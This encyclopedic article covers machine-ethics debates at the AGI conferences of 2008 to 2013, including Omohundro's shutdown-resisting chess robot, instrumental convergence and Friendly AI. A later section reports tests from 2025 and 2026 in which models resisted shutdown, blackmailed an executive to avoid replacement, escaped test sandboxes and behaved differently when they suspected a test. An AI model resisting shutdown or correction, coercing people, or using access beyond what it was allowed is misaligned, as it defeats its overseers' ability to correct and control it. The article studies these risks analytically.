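# Machine ethics debates at the AGI conferences, 2008 to 2013

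## The conferences, the people and the ideas they shared

The AGI conferences are research meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. The series began in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2008, and each meeting is named after its year (AGI-08, AGI-09 and so on). The organisers wanted to build thinking machines, and most of the papers dealt with reasoning, learning and the design of whole minds. From the first meeting, the organisers also set aside time to discuss how such a machine would treat people.

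Between 2008 and 2013, two camps disagreed about how to make general AI safe. Researchers around the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, feared that a general AI without some assurance of safety would probably lead to disaster. Ben Goertzel, Mark Waser, J. Storrs Hall, Bill Hibbard and others thought a machine could become benevolent by more ordinary means: evolved cooperation, moral education, the design of its mind, or learning from people.

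### A partial break with mainstream AI

The founders complained that AI had given up its original aim. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel described most of the field as "narrow AI", programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as playing chess, diagnosing disease, driving a car or proving theorems. They granted that some of these programs were extremely successful, but a chess program cannot apply its skill to medicine. In 2006 the computer scientist Pei Wang of Temple University likewise argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI should concentrate on general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment and cope with insufficient knowledge and resources.

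The name "Artificial General Intelligence" came from a book. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a collection of papers, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he did not much like the phrase but liked the alternatives less. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the term in 1997, in an article on future technology and its risks.

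According to Wang's introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, mainstream AI researchers did not widely accept the general approach, so its supporters started their own conferences in 2008 and journal in 2009, and set up a society. Wang edited the first conference's proceedings with Goertzel, who ran the company Novamente, and Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis.

The AGI conferences never broke completely with mainstream AI research. The AGI Conference's *Call For Papers* (2008) announced that the second meeting would take place "in cooperation with AAAI", the main American professional association for AI research. AAAI's president had also commissioned a panel on the long-term influence of AI on society, and its brief included the prospect of "human-level" machine abilities (AAAI, 2009). The AGI conferences differed in that the people discussing the dangers shared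 a programme with the people trying to build the machines.

### Six conferences, from Memphis to Beijing

AGI-08 took place in Memphis in March 2008. The AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Papers* lists 32 full-length papers, nine position statements and nine workshop papers. The programme on the AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Conference* page shows one contribution to the main sessions that dealt directly with ethics, a talk by the roboticist Ronald Arkin on building ethical limits into robots that can kill.

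The rest came in a workshop after the conference. Futurist meetings had been discussing the effects of AGI for years, the organisers wrote in the AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Workshop on the Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications*, but often without knowing the technical details. They wanted a discussion that started from the current state of the science. Several positions that people went on to dispute for the next five years had their first airing at these conferences that day:

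- Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, presented "The Basic AI Drives", on subgoals such as self-protection that serve almost any final goal.
- Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed stages of ethical development for AGI systems, on the model of a growing child.
- Hall, an engineer and writer on nanotechnology, spoke on "Engineering Utopia".
- Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made a case for open-source AI.
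- Hugo de Garis, who was then trying to build an artificial brain in China, foresaw an "Artilect War" over whether humanity should create godlike machines at all.

About a hundred people came to AGI-09 in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009. Goertzel (2009) reported in *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence* that most were academics, along with a substantial group of start-up founders and independent researchers and a few people from firms such as Google and General Electric. Interest was growing, and the conference received 67 papers, of which the committee accepted 33 as full papers and 13 as position papers (Goertzel, 2009, *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*).

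This time the organisers announced a full day on the future of AI. In their call for papers, in the AGI Conference's *The Future of AI* (2009), they set out both sides of the coming argument. One was that if AI can improve itself, machines smarter than people will soon follow machines as smart as people, and might then seize power. The other was that if engineers can make AI smarter than humans, they should also be able to make it morally better, and people might then have a duty to obey it. The advance programme included a debate between de Garis and Hall and a panel on "hard takeoff", a very fast rise from roughly human to far greater intelligence. The published timetable covers only the afternoon. The logician Selmer Bringsjord opened it with "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All". Goertzel followed with a talk on whether the best path to ethical AGI is "sousveillance", in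 which ordinary people watch the powerful as well as being watched by them. Waser, an independent researcher who later became the most persistent speaker on the subject, then gave "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines".

A year later, in Lugano, Switzerland, Waser was on the main programme. His paper "Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines" came in the last technical session, "Visions & Ideas" (AGI Conference, 2010). At the closing workshop, Roko Mijic spoke on "Bootstrapping safe AGI goal systems" and Waser gave remarks on AGI ethics. These few talks were part of a four-day programme that dealt mainly with learning algorithms, reasoning and tests of intelligence.

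AGI-11, at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, in August 2011, gave ethics its fullest hearing. More than 200 people attended, the most so far, and several noticed less of a maverick feel and more of a sense of "normal science", in Goertzel's account as the Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* quotes it. On the afternoon before the main conference, a workshop session under the title "Ethics of Advanced AGI" put the rival camps side by side. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2011) lists these talks among others:

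| Speaker | Subject of the talk |
|---|---|
| Steve Omohundro | How to design the infrastructure around AGI so that it is safe and does good |
| Anna Salamon | Whether copying a human brain in software could help to make AGI safe |
| Carl Shulman | Making an AGI averse to risk as a safety measure |
| Mark Waser | Universal benevolence as a simpler, safer and wiser aim than Friendly AI |
| Itamar Arel | The danger that learning from rewards produces a hostile AGI |
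| Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt | Nine ways to tilt an open-source AGI towards friendliness |

The session consisted of an introduction and eight talks in 80 minutes, followed by a panel discussion. At about nine minutes each, the talks were too short to settle much. The subject had also entered the main conference program. The poster papers included Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures" and Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value". Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring gave two talks in the main sessions on what artificial agents do when they can modify themselves or deceive their own senses.

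In December 2012 the conference moved to Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a keynote on "The Superintelligence Control Problem", the roboticist David Hanson gave one on "Growing Friendly AGI", and Hibbard presented two papers on safe design, according to the programme in PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* (2012). Bostrom's institute at Oxford organised a separate, overlapping meeting on the impacts and risks of AGI, as the editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence* records.

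The subject then almost disappeared. AGI-13, held in Beijing from 31 July to 3 August 2013, had workshops on formal models and on probability theory, and sessions on AGI in Asia and on robots. No title in the AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2013) or among the 23 proceedings papers listed in dblp's *AGI 2013* (2013) mentions ethics, safety or Friendly AI. Titles are a crude measure, since a talk on motivation or autonomy may well have touched on safety, and the schedule's titles don't show what was said in panel discussion. Still, AGI-13 had no counterpart to the workshops of 2008 to 2011 or to Hibbard's papers of the previous winter.

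### The Singularity Institute, inside and outside

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence had grown up around Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, and it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its central project was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for advanced AI whose design ensures that it acts for human benefit. Money, titles and programmes tied the Institute to the AGI conferences, so it was not an outside critic of them.

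In 2008 the Institute and Novamente provided the first funding for OpenCog, the open-source AGI project that Goertzel led and that supplied many of the examples in these debates. Goertzel became the Institute's Director of Research, but in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) he recalled that he "never actually directed any research there apart from OpenCog". The tie weakened after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the Institute's leader. When the Institute decided that OpenCog was no longer part of its focus, Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. This is only Goertzel's account, and it comes from a post attacking the Institute's main thesis, where he had little reason to exaggerate the connection. In the same post he thanked the Institute for helping OpenCog get started.

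Bruce Klein, who helped organise AGI-08, belonged to both Novamente and the Singularity Institute in 2007, according to a footnote in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Salamon, Shulman and Yudkowsky, all from the Institute, appeared on the AGI-11 programme. So the argument was largely between acquaintances who sat on each other's boards and spoke at each other's events.

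The Institute had helped pay for the start of OpenCog in 2008, but by late 2010 the debate had turned sharp. When Goertzel wrote about his work on the project, readers influenced by the Institute replied that they hoped it would fail, because an AGI without a proof of safety might kill everyone.

### Four ideas behind the debate

Speakers on both sides took certain notions for granted. One is the **utility function**, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which an agent then tries to make as high as possible. An agent seldom knows for certain what its actions will lead to, so it multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

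EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. Suppose a household robot scores 10 for delivering a cup of tea and 0 for failing. A short route past a vase succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and a longer route 90 per cent. The expected utilities are 9.5 and 9, so the robot takes the short route, even if it breaks the vase on every second trip, because the vase has no number. If the designers subtract 8 for a broken vase, the short route drops to 5.5 and the robot goes round. The robot has become no kinder. Its designers have remembered the vase.

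**Reinforcement learning** does away with the need to write down a value for every outcome. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward over time. Designers usually make later rewards count for less, so that the agent maximises

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

with γ somewhere between 0 and 1. Take a program in a maze that receives 1 at the exit and nothing elsewhere, with γ at 0.9. Getting out on the third step is worth 0.81, and on the tenth about 0.39. After enough trial and error the program favours the short way out, though nobody has shown it the route. The method had a strong presence at the conferences. Richard Sutton, co-author of its standard textbook, gave the keynote at AGI-10, and Arel, a machine-learning researcher, took part in talks on what it might mean for society in 2008 and 2011. Its weak point, to which several of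 the later disputes return, is that the agent learns to pursue whatever earns the reward, and that may differ from what the designers wanted.

**Self-improvement** means that an AI system redesigns itself, or designs its successor, and the improved version then does the next round of design. How fast this goes depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. If a system needs twelve months to double its ability, and every further doubling takes just as long, ten doublings take ten years, and people have time to watch and react. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, all ten fit inside two years, and the last five take less than a month in total. This second pattern is a hard takeoff. The arithmetic leaves out the possibility that real systems could stall or run into limits of hardware or data.

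In 2010, Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff was possible but thought it very unlikely until some system had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human. He expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. Researchers who expect gradual progress can plan to study the ethics of early systems by experiment and correct mistakes, while those who expect a sudden jump have to get the design right beforehand.

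**Machine ethics**, the study of how to make machines that reason or act morally, was by this time an academic field that included philosophers, logicians and roboticists. It usually dealt with machines that had limited jobs, such as the military robots in Arkin's paper at AGI-08. Arkin proposed control software that would keep the robots' use of force within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Such a robot might identify a legitimate target beside a hospital, check the planned strike against its rules, and hold fire. Arkin could assume that the machine would stay as its engineers had built it and that people understood the rules better than it did. Neither assumption holds for a system that rewrites itself and outthinks its makers, so the Friendly AI camp thought it faced a different problem.

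### What the attendees believed

Surveys of attendees give some idea of the wider audience's views on these matters. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 participants at AGI-09. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked at research organisations or companies, and one was a patent attorney. All but four of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research.

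Their median estimate gave AI a 50 per cent chance of passing the Turing test, that is, of holding a conversation well enough to pass as human, by 2040. The 10 and 90 per cent dates were 2020 and 2075, in the summary by AI Impacts, *AGI-09 Survey*. Respondents disagreed strongly about the timing and order of the milestones, and most favoured combining several techniques over any single one, reported Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*

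The researchers also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass the test came from an open-source project, the United States military, or a company seeking profit. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that four respondents put the risk above 60 per cent in every case. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders, so most thought it mattered who built the machine first. Some feared the machine itself, and others feared the people who would control it.

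The survey's 21 respondents, from a conference of about a hundred people, cannot represent AI researchers as a whole. Müller and Bostrom point out that they answered on paper and not anonymously, and that the response rate is unknown. People who attend a conference on building AGI also tend to believe that someone can build it soon. It is hard to see the broad agreement that the survey paper reports with a 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary. In that poll, 41 per cent of 123 respondents thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent answered "never".

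After AGI-11, James Barrat, a writer and documentary maker, and Goertzel emailed attendees a simpler survey with two questions. Sixty people replied, out of more than 200 registrations. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90 per cent before 2100, and that about 85 per cent agreed it would be "a net positive event for humankind". The second question allowed only "true" or "false", and many respondents complained about this. Someone who saw a 60 per cent chance of utopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction could reasonably have answered "true". Respondents also had to define AGI for themselves.

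Müller and Bostrom's own poll, about ten days after the Oxford meetings of 2012, let people spread their bets. It drew 72 replies from 111 participants, and for comparison the two also polled the hundred most cited living authors in AI, of whom 29 answered. They asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and what its long-run effect on humanity would be. These are the average probabilities:

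| Long-run effect | AGI participants | Most cited AI authors |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 28% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 12% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 12% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 24% | 8% |

The AGI participants thought both the best and worst outcomes more likely than the cited authors did, and gave catastrophe three times the probability. They also expected faster progress after the first human-level machine. Their median estimate of the chance of machines far beyond human performance was 15 per cent within two years of that point and 90 per cent within thirty years, compared with 5 and 50 per cent among the cited authors. Even at the AGI conferences, then, only a minority expected a hard takeoff, though nearly all expected superhuman machines eventually.

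The Oxford figures have their own bias. Many respondents had just heard Bostrom's keynote on the control problem, and he and Müller had invited them to answer. The AGI participants were also the keenest to reply, and they typically predicted earlier dates than the other groups, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) observes. Wording can matter as much as the choice of respondents. In later surveys of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour differed from that for high-level machine intelligence by more than 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this result as a warning about all such polls.

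## Basic AI drives: why almost any goal could make a machine dangerous

In his AGI-08 paper, Steve Omohundro gave the name "basic AI drives" to subgoals that serve almost any final goal. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro rejects the assumption that an AI with a harmless goal will be harmless. He argues that a machine can do damage without being programmed to be hostile, because the damage helps with whatever it is doing.

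### The argument and the drives

At the Memphis workshop Omohundro had ten minutes and gave only the basic structure. By an intelligent system Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, meant one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms makes no difference. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
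2. It can predict the effects of its actions, including actions that change its own software, hardware or goal.
3. For almost any goal, success becomes more likely if the system keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources.
4. The goal attaches no cost to harm done along the way.
5. The system is able to secure these advantages for less than they are worth to the goal.

It follows that the system will resist being switched off, protect its goal and gather resources, unless its designers have built in a safeguard. The last two premises are easy to overlook. Omohundro conveys the first, that the system is able to secure these advantages, with the words "sufficiently powerful". He conveys the second, that its goal doesn't count harm as a negative, by remarking that a simple chess-playing goal gives no negative weight to murder.

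The drives come out of these premises one at a time:

- Self-improvement: a more efficient algorithm costs the system effort once and pays off for the rest of its existence. A mistake in the rewriting would last just as long, so the system also has reason to study its own workings first.
- Consistent preferences: suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it pays $10 for each move, then after three moves it is $30 poorer and back where it started. By a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, an agent can rule out such losses only by acting as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro inferred that self-improving systems would remove their inconsistencies and write their goals down as utility functions.
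- Goal preservation: if someone changes a book-loving system's goal to burning books, it will burn books from then on. Judged by the goal it has now, few outcomes are worse, so it has reason to block the change.
- Self-protection: a machine that is off achieves nothing further. It therefore has reason to prevent damage, keep backups and spread copies of itself over several places.
- Resource acquisition: space, time, energy and matter help with almost any task. Trade is one way to get them and theft is another, as Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives*, and the goal itself does not rank one above the other.
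- Efficiency: the system gains by moving resources from parts of itself where they do little to parts where they do more, until an extra unit would add the same amount everywhere.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions to goal preservation. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute had suggested that a system might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to a rival as a deterrent. A system might also delete part of a utility function that takes up too much storage. In the 2013 version, a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept a partial change of goals to escape destruction.

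### The chess robot in numbers

Omohundro's main example is a robot whose utility is the number of chess games it wins. To use invented figures, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and its operators come to switch it off. If it lets them, it wins no more games. If it resists, it has a 60 per cent chance of staying on, so it expects 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 wins and therefore resists. The designers can reverse the choice by subtracting a penalty of more than 600 for resisting.

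| Situation | Expected wins if switched off | Expected wins if it resists | Penalty that reverses the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 wins ahead, 60% chance of staying on | 0 | 600 | More than 600 |
| 1,000 wins ahead, 1% chance of staying on | 0 | 10 | More than 10 |
| 100,000 wins ahead, 60% chance of staying on | 0 | 60,000 | More than 60,000 |
| One game left, which it would win 90% of the time, and a 60% chance of staying on | 0 | 0.54 | More than 0.54 |
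| 1,000 wins ahead and a 60% chance of staying on, but a replacement would win 1,200 games and those count too | 1,200 | 1,080 | None needed |

A penalty of 700 for resisting would deter the first robot, but not one that has improved enough to expect 100,000 wins. The designers also have to define "resisting" correctly. Omohundro warned that a capable system would try to get around any barrier, for example by building a second agent to do what it is forbidden to do itself.

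The robot with a better replacement accepts being switched off, because its goal includes wins by any machine. If it resisted and failed, the replacement would still play, so resisting gives an expected 600 + 0.4 × 1,200 = 1,080 wins, fewer than the 1,200 from accepting. The robot has reason to protect its own survival only as a means to winning games.

Designers could also credit the robot with wins for being switched off. *Stopping Superintelligence* argues more generally that a carefully engineered utility function can produce a system that does not mind being stopped. In the first row of the table, the robot expects 1,000 wins if left running, so a credit of exactly 1,000 makes it indifferent to being switched off. At 1,200 it would have a reason to provoke its operators into switching it off, and at 800 it would still resist. The designers would have to keep adjusting the credit as the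 robot's prospects changed.

### Omohundro's place between the camps

Omohundro, who was not on the Singularity Institute's staff, addressed the paper to the people building AGI. In the talk, Omohundro claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful system would develop the drives, "including all the systems we have discussed at this conference". Omohundro had expected people to respond by working out safer designs, but recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that audience members at earlier lectures had stood up "red in the face" and screamed.

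The idea was more useful to the Institute because it gave a reason to fear machines that nobody had designed to be dangerous. Shulman's comments led to additions to the paper. In 2010 the Institute published Shulman's own paper on the drives, which the EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* page lists.

Omohundro's remedies overlapped with both sides' positions. At the 2012 Oxford meeting, according to *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Omohundro called for formal methods that would prove systems safe, which was close to the Institute's position. But Omohundro also thought trying to stop machines from improving themselves was hopeless, and wanted builders to give them cooperative goals within a system of laws like the one that restrains human sociopaths. Goertzel's side could accept most of that without giving up on building AGI soon.

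### Bostrom's more careful version

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom restated the argument as the **instrumental convergence thesis**, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. The paper also sets out the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

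Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that a strong will might resist. People fill in tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody says they have a drive to do so. Whether these aims are useful also depends on the agent's circumstances. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that arrives after others have taken the accessible resources may have nothing to gain from expansion. Bostrom admitted that strategic considerations among rivals of similar power complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

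This version is weaker than Omohundro's and easier to defend, since it is no longer a prediction about every advanced system. But for a system with no serious rival, Bostrom's conclusion is just as bleak. A machine built to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people only until turning on them would yield more digits.

### Do real systems maximise a utility function?

The 2008 argument is weakest where it moves from "this system has a goal" to "this system will become a utility maximiser". In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it nearly certain that a generic AI design *could* develop the drives. They thought the claim that it very likely *would* develop them needed further assumptions, for which they found no real evidence in the 2008 paper.

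Their test case was human beings, who are intelligent and have goals, yet many make no effort to become more rational, and some turn down powerful careers. A reader replied under the post that this proves little, because rationality is a means, and someone who gives up a little of it for pleasure is trading a means for an end, as people do when they spend money on holidays. The reply explains why people trade some thinking for pleasure, but it explains less well why some people never try to make their preferences consistent.

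Armstrong and colleagues also found gaps in the use of von Neumann's theorem. An inconsistent agent can lose money repeatedly, but it may seldom meet anyone who exploits it. People fall for extended warranties without going bankrupt. An agent that occasionally loses small sums has no strong reason to rebuild its mind, particularly since a strict maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out. If the agent does not fully understand its own values, it might permanently lose some of them. Working out the expected utility of every possible action would also take far more computation than any real machine could perform. Bostrom partly agreed, noting that agents who do not expect to meet a clever bookmaker lose little by having some incoherent beliefs.

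Another difficulty is that any series of decisions maximises some utility function. A robot that switches itself off, for example, maximises a function that gives one point for switching off. So nobody can predict what a machine will do from the fact that it maximises utility unless they also know the function. Omohundro's predictions depend on the function being fairly simple and scoring the state of the world over a long period.

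Other critics doubted that advanced AI would take this form. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that the frightening scenarios assume a logic-based design with explicit goal statements and a utility calculation on top. Nobody had built a general intelligence that way. Human beings, the only general intelligences that existed, seemed to work by balancing a great many weak constraints against each other, with no single goal statement that could go wrong. According to the editorial for the Oxford papers, a superintelligence might have no goals at all.

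*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the game. This is correct for ordinary chess programs, which compare board positions. No board position contains a power switch, so the program cannot predict the effects of being unplugged. Omohundro's robot, however, has a model of the room, its operators and itself. The objection shows that skill at a task is not enough to give a machine these drives.

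These criticisms weaken Omohundro's claim about perfect rationality more than his case for the drives. A system needs some ability to plan and some persistence in its task to work out that it cannot finish a job after someone has switched it off, but it does not need a consistent utility function. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, re-examined the theory from four directions, including moral realism and the messiness of human motives, and judged the criticisms serious but not conclusive.

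### Small goals and short horizons

A modest goal ought to be safer. The robot in the table with one game left can gain at most one win, so a penalty of 1 will always restrain it. Discounting future wins has a similar effect. If the robot wins one game per period and each win counts for 0.9 of the one before, its future is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 wins. A 60 per cent chance of staying on is then worth 6 wins, so any penalty above 6 is enough to restrain it.

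Bostrom illustrated a reason for caution with an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can never be quite certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. It can check again, then build better instruments and check with those. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if nothing else would add more, the agent keeps checking and acquiring resources to do so.

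The example assumes that the agent loses nothing it values by using resources. Suppose another check would raise its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. The gain is 0.0009 of the value of success, so a penalty of 0.001 for each check would make the agent stop. Goals can also work against the drives directly. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. So "almost any goal" is too strong. The drives follow for open-ended goals and for limited goals with no penalty for effort, and designers have to add that penalty and set it at the right size.

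### A formal model of taking resources

In 2016 two researchers at MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was by then called, turned part of the argument into mathematics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into *n* regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions are open to it there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is a sum over the regions, each scored by its final state:

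U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ).

The agent always carries out the best plan available. It is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there changes the region's score. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions that may need resources to start but uses none of them up and produces new ones, such as building solar panels that generate more energy than it took to make them.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *h*, where people live. The first theorem shows that if *h* offers a cheap lunch that is compatible with an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from *h*, though leaving the region alone may be equally good. The second theorem gives a condition under which it is not. Let *u* be the best result the agent can get elsewhere without outside resources. If the resources it takes from *h* would make possible a plan worth more than *u*, then *every*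 optimal plan takes resources from *h*.

A third theorem covers an agent that cares about *h* to a limited degree. If Δ is the largest difference that events in *h* can make to its utility, the agent still takes the resources whenever they let it achieve a result elsewhere worth more than *u* + Δ. Suppose the agent can reach a utility of 100 without the resources and 130 with them. If events in *h* can change its utility by at most 20, it takes the resources, since 130 is more than 120. If they can change it by 40, the theorem no longer applies, and what happens depends on the details. The same calculation applies to the chess robot's penalty.

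The paper's toy example is a universe of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and it scores points for 1s in certain regions. If a region doesn't count toward its score, the agent burns every bit there, or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere. If the region does count, the agent turns bits into 1s and burns most of the rest. Either way, the agent changes the region, which is bad for any inhabitants who preferred a particular pattern of 0s and 1s.

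Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the theorems mathematically easy and say they will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems' value is in making the assumptions explicit. They assume an ideal agent, which no one can build, that maximises perfectly and knows more or less everything. The regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, and extra resources never harm it. Other agents appear only as things whose behaviour it can predict. The theorems concern resources, and the model handles self-preservation only crudely because the agent is treated as separate from the world it acts on.

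The model makes precise the dispute with Mark Waser, who held that cooperation is itself useful for almost any goal and makes intelligent machines ethical. In the model, the agent trades with people only while it gains more by trading than by taking resources by force.

### Tests of 2025 and 2026

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks trained first on text and then with rewards, and they carry out long tasks as agents. No one has written a utility function into them, so their behaviour is evidence about whether something like the basic AI drives appears without one.

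In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research (2025) gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind suspected that the model had two conflicting orders and was following the one to finish the problems. When they added a statement that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. This result counts against a fixed urge to survive and fits Omohundro's argument rather well, since he treats self-protection only as a means of completing the task.

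In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic put 16 models into simulated companies. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and found compromising information about that executive. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not estimate how often they would do this in everyday use. In a variant where Claude Opus 4 could say whether it thought the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested.

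In 2026 the concern shifted to AI models gaining unauthorised access to computer systems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review that followed, which found that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems without permission. A fourth case came to light in August. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

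The four Claude cases are weak evidence for a drive to acquire resources. The models were taking cybersecurity tests without the safeguards of the released versions, and gaining access was the kind of thing the exercise called for. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic nonetheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents as the reason in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. There it also put unwanted actions at under 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored, and attributed them to the model's efforts to finish the user's task.

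Anthropic ran a more controlled test with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that the newer model is also better at finding software vulnerabilities, so the behaviour did not simply increase with ability.

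Anthropic's training may have made the model better at respecting limits, or the model may behave well when it suspects a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), a pre-release version raised the possibility of an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. The sandbox figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

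Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that is present *unless* designers counteract it, which makes it hard to tell whether the result supports his claim. The 39 per cent figure seems to show the drive, but the fall to 3.1 per cent is what his definition would lead us to expect if designers had counteracted it. The fall does count against anyone who thought ordinary training could not weaken the drives, provided that the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.

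## Friendly AI and the demand for proof

If Omohundro was right that a capable machine has reason to protect whatever goal it has, its designers may get only one chance to choose that goal. The Singularity Institute wanted to choose the right goal in advance and, ideally, to prove that the machine would keep it. Yudkowsky had set out this project in 2001 in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which described the design features a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. Goertzel thought the Institute overstated the danger and that nobody could produce such a proof.

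### Why one missing value could matter

*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011), a poster paper at AGI-11, describes two common reactions to the problem of building such an AI. Some people propose a simple design that they believe is enough. Others reply that constraining our creations is undesirable or unnecessary. Yudkowsky thought the problem had a solution, but not a simple one. He thought the AI should learn human values in detail and inherit them as a starting point for further reflection.

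This advice rests on the **complexity of value**, the claim that human values have no short description. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, freedom and novelty. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, holds that nobody could encode Frankena's list in one page of code. Many of the items come in valuable and worthless forms, and no simple rule separates the two. The article concedes that nobody can be certain whether value is complex without first settling what makes anything valuable.

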